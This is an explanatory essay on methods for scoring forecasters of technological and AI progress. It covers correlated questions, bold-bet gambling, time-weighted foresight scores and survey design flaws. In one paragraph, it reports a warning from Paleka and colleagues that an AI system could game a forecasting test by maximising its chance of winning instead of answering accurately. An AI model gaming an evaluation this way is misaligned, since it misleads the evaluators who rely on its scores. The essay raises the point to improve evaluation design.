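Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of yes or no, and each person may answer only a few questions. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with Bayesian Signal Detection Models* (Steyvers, Wallsten and colleagues, 2014) adapts signal detection theory to both problems. A simpler check is to pick one event that happened and one that didn't, and see which the forecaster thought more likely. A forecaster with a d-prime of 1.0 gives the higher probability to the event that happened in about 76% of such pairs, compared with 64% for a d-prime of 0.5 and 50% for guessing.

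Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare disasters, and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that is no help with extreme events. Tetlock and colleagues replied that forecasters should get better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, and policymakers should decide how many false alarms to tolerate. A government preparing for a dangerous technology might reasonably listen to the bolder of two equally skilled forecasters. But Tetlock and colleagues concede that methods for improving forecasts probably help less as events become rarer. They had tested these methods on events that question writers thought 10% to 90% likely, and forecasters often give technological breakthroughs a much lower chance than that.

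### Why ten AI questions may count as one

Because different measures of AI progress tend to beat forecasts together, someone who correctly guesses the pace will get most of the questions right, and someone who guesses wrongly will miss most of them. A formula for correlated measurements shows how much this reduces the evidence. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies it to repeated answers from AI systems, but it works for any set of equally correlated measurements:

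effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the correlation between a forecaster's errors on any two of them. The effective number is the number of unrelated questions that would measure the forecaster's ability just as precisely.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number for 10 questions | For 100 questions | Most that any number of questions can give |
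|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.73 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Epoch AI compared how AI models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was nearly as high (0.68) for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If forecast errors were as strongly correlated, ten correct answers about AI would be little more evidence of skill than one.

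That is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI notes that any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, which raises the correlation without showing that forecasters' errors are correlated. In another Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores, which suggests a correlation of 0.5 or a little less. Forecast errors could be even less correlated. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, forecasts were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others.

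Researchers could estimate the effective number of independent questions directly from forecast errors. For each question, they would subtract the forecast from the outcome and divide by the uncertainty the forecaster had stated. They would then average these scaled errors over all the questions in each year. If ten errors were unrelated, their average would have a tenth of the variance of a single error. If one underlying pace drove them all, the average would vary as much as a single error does. The effective number is the variance of a single error divided by the variance of the yearly average. For example, if the yearly average had 72% of the variance of a single error, ten questions would be worth about 1.4 independent ones. With only four or five years of data, this estimate would be rough.

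Organisers of forecasting contests often assume that questions are unrelated. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for AI forecasters, makes this assumption and warns that it could make differences between systems look more certain than they are. The benchmark's questions cover many subjects, so the problem is probably small, but it would be serious in a contest about AI alone.

One partial remedy is to ask conditional questions. For example, organisers could ask what the best score on a mathematics benchmark will be next year if AI's time horizon doubles by then. Guessing the pace correctly gives no advantage on such a question, so the answers show more about judgement.

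### Bold bets that look like foresight

Correlated questions can also reward gambling. Suppose ten questions will all resolve yes if AI progress speeds up and no if it doesn't, and the evidence makes a speed-up 50% likely. An honest forecaster answers 50% to all ten and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler who answers 95% scores 0.0025 if progress speeds up and 0.9025 if it doesn't. That averages 0.45, much worse than the honest forecaster, but the gambler still wins half the time. If a second gambler answers 5%, one of the two is certain to beat the honest forecaster.

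In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI system could do well in a forecasting test by maximising its chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. People already do this, and the paper cites the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted it. They recommend scoring people over several periods, with new forecasting dates as well as new questions, so that one election or one AI breakthrough can't decide every round. A gambler with an even chance of being right in each period has only a 1 in 32 chance of being right in five independent periods.

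People can make overconfident forecasts without trying to win anything. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers to answer about 30 questions on AI. Half asked for a probability, and half for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. He promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to show how their predictions had held up.

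Before any question could be scored, Carlini (2025) found a problem with people's 90% ranges for how well the best AI system would do in programming contests. The ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that no possible result fell inside more than half of them. For people to be right 90% of the time, at least 90% of their ranges would have to overlap at some point.

Carlini reports the same overconfidence on every question among readers, whether they expected AI to transform society or to fade. Some gave a range as narrow as $300 billion to $500 billion for the value of the leading AI company. On the programming question, some readers' highest guess was below the level Carlini thinks AI had already reached when they answered.

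This check shows how easily a group can produce people who appear to have foresight. When many people give narrow ranges spread across the scale, a few will be almost exactly right. The check doesn't show that people underreact, because narrow ranges can be too high or too low, and readers of a researcher's website aren't typical of the public.

### Measuring how early someone was right

A Brier score calculated from a single forecast can't show whether a person saw a change coming two years ahead or two weeks ahead. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking each person's forecast over the whole time a question is open and giving later errors more weight. With the simplest weights, an error on day 50 counts 50 times as much as an error on day 1. A person who gives no forecast on a given day gets the score for complete ignorance, so waiting for better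 information has no advantage.

Suppose a question is open for four quarters and the event then happens. Farah gives 80%, 80%, 20% and 20%, while Gus gives 20%, 20%, 80% and 80%. Both have an unweighted average score of 0.34. If the quarters are weighted 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, Farah scores 0.46 and Gus 0.22.

Schuler and colleagues prefer Gus even though Farah was right first. They reason that questions get easier as evidence accumulates, so someone who was right early and wrong later was probably lucky at the start. People with real foresight either stay with a good early forecast or improve a poor one. When they applied their method to 9,694 people and 498 questions from a geopolitical tournament, it favoured superforecasters more than the other scores did. The results also suggested that training in probability and working in teams, which had improved ordinary scores, may not improve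 foresight in this sense.

Researchers could also measure a person's lead on a technology directly, by counting the months between the date their probability passed 50% and stayed above it and the date the group's median did. Someone who always says 80% would have a long lead on every technology that took off, so researchers would have to limit false alarms. They could raise each person's threshold until at most one in ten of the technologies that stalled passed it. The person who always says 80% would then need a threshold above 80%, which none of their forecasts would pass, so they would no longer have a lead.

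A forecast without probabilities can still be graded on timing, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did when they compared actual progress with the pace predicted in AI 2027. This preserves more information than marking the forecast wrong, but it works only for quantities that have changed, so it can't grade a forecast of a technology that never arrives.

### Better information or better judgement

An insider who has seen an unreleased model may beat everyone else for several months without having better judgement. Researchers could separate better information from better judgement by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants a short briefing before they forecast, covering the latest results, the recent doubling time and any known limits on growth. If the briefing lets ordinary participants match the early forecasters, the early forecasters had been better informed. If a gap remains among participants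 who received the briefing, it probably comes from judgement.

Outdated facts partly explain why many forecasts of AI were too low. People could also show skill by finding facts that others overlook, so an organiser should ask participants to forecast both before and after a briefing on the current facts.

Good judgement seems to be partly a stable trait. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found that forecasters' scores on intelligence tests taken before a geopolitical tournament consistently predicted their accuracy. They also estimated skill from people's past accuracy, adjusting for how long before the outcome each forecast came.

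*Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* uses a similar method to compare people who answered different questions at different times. It estimates how hard each question was and gives more credit for being right on hard ones. This is fair when questions are hard for many different reasons. But if they are hard only because AI moved faster than most people expected, the method would give extra credit to anyone who always expects fast change.

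### Questions that nobody can score yet

Many of the most important questions about technology won't be answered for decades, so researchers can't yet reward people for accuracy. They can instead reward people for predicting what other participants will say. If participants expect the others to be honest and well informed, their best strategy is to work out what is most likely true.

Scoring people on how well they predict other judges' answers has a weakness when the aim is to find people who see change early. Someone who correctly believes that the other judges are all too cautious will score better by predicting their caution than by giving an honest forecast. The problem is smaller when the judges will vote after the events. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress up to then as slow, moderate or rapid.

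The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the organisers at first misreported as the chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why the difference matters. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that a panelist would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress had been rapid and 20% of the time if it hadn't. Then the expected share of panelists choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

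The calculation also works in reverse. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance if they understood the question, but a 23% chance if they misread it. Readers can't tell from the published average which way the experts read the question. The full question, including descriptions of the three scenarios, took up three and a half pages, and a superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

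Even for someone who reads the question correctly, the best answer depends on the scoring method. Under squared error, which the panel uses, it is the average share. Under absolute error, it would be the median share, which titotal puts at 20% in a similar example because progress probably won't be rapid. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long survey.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, defended the question on the grounds that it can be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. He also argued that asking about the panel is useful when one member is stubborn and would choose "rapid" whatever happened, and that the report's main findings rest on other evidence as well. titotal accepted that the problem affects only one of 18 questions, but suggested asking for three things separately:

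- the expert's own probability of each scenario
- the probability that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice
- the share of the panel that would agree with the expert if the expert turned out to be right

The organisers could score answers about the panel and still learn what each expert believes.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also objected that the "slow" scenario already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. At the time, users of the forecasting site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general-purpose household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario had no lower option, and that label on such an ambitious scenario may have raised their idea of normal progress. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift forecasts of human-level AI by 10 to 15 years. To find out who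 saw AI coming early, a researcher therefore has to compare answers to identical questions.

### A decisive test

A decisive test would start with a list of perhaps 40 technologies from different fields, such as batteries, gene therapies, robotics, new materials and AI. The organisers would publish the questions and deadlines before anyone knew the results. Long-range technology forecasts have failed more often than they have succeeded, so a broad list will include some technologies that stall and some that don't, without the organisers having to know which are which. Each field would contribute only a few questions, so no single trend could decide the result.

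Participants would then have to beat trend extrapolation, which researchers have already tested on about 50 technologies. A simple measure is the percentage by which a participant improves on its score. If trend extrapolation scores 0.12 and a participant scores 0.09, the improvement is 25%. Anyone who only extends the trend line would get zero, however well the line predicted the outcome. This helps identify people with unusual judgement, but following a trend that others doubt is also a skill, so the organisers should also compare participants with the other forecasters.

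The Brier score alone isn't suitable for finding people who foresee rare breakthroughs. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are effectively coin tosses and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A person who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. A person who knows nothing special about the rare events but improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10, which is better. A logarithmic score would help because it heavily penalises giving a tiny probability to something that happens. If a breakthrough occurs, the Brier penalty for giving it 1% instead of 10% is about a fifth larger, while the logarithmic penalty is twice as large.

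Forty unrelated yes-or-no questions still wouldn't be enough to identify a skilled forecaster. If half of the technologies took off, a person with a d-prime of 1.0 and no bias toward yes or no would get about 28 right. But about 8 of every 1,000 people who guessed at random would also get at least 28. If all 1,000 answered a second list of 40, there would be less than a one in ten chance that any of them got at least 28 on both lists.

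A strict pass mark would also exclude many skilled people, since someone with a d-prime of 1.0 would reach 28 on both lists only about a quarter of the time. The organisers would learn more by taking the top scorers on the first list and checking their average on the second. If the top scorers were just lucky, their average would fall to about 20 out of 40. If they all had a d-prime of 1.0, it would be near 28.

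Such a test would take years. AI systems seem to offer a faster way, because researchers could ask one to forecast the fate of old technologies using only information from the time. Paleka and colleagues found that this is hard to do fairly. When they limited a web search for Wuhan to pages from before December 2018, the results still prominently featured its virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If someone in 2025 tests a system on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026.

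### What the existing data can show

The table compares the main collections of forecasts by what a test of early foresight needs.

| Forecasts | Questions fixed before the outcome | Technologies that stalled as well as ones that took off | Same people tested in separate periods | Changes in probability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, 2011–2015 | Yes | No, mostly geopolitics | Yes | Yes |
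| 2022 existential risk tournament | Yes | Yes, including AI and climate technology | No | Only during the tournament |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Yes | No, AI only | Yes, until 2028 | On repeated questions |
| AI Digest survey | Yes | No, AI only | Only if people return each year | No |
| Carlini's survey | Yes | No, AI only | No, one set of answers | No |
| State of AI Report | Yes | No, AI only | Yes | No |
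| Mullins's review of old forecasts | No | Yes | No | No |

No collection has all four features. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions each year and never edits them. But its writers grade their own predictions, and they don't give probabilities, so readers can't tell how confident they were. ForecastBench covers many subjects, but only 259 of its 6,402 questions were about science and technology in a count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce. More than half of all the questions came from a single database of armed conflicts.

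The panel is the best source for tracking how individuals change their minds, because the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to repeat questions. The institute also plans to identify its most accurate panelists and examine what they believe about other topics. If it selects them on AI questions alone, it may mostly find the people who expected the fastest progress. Adding questions about other technologies to the remaining surveys would help the institute distinguish those people from people with better judgement.

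The 2022 tournament has the best mix of subjects, and its next questions resolve in 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they will cover green hydrogen, removing carbon dioxide from the air, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that last outcome a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if Bostrom says yes, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one if he says no. If he says no, the hydrogen and carbon questions will therefore be needed to tell whether the experts' higher forecasts came from better judgement or from expecting too much of every technology.
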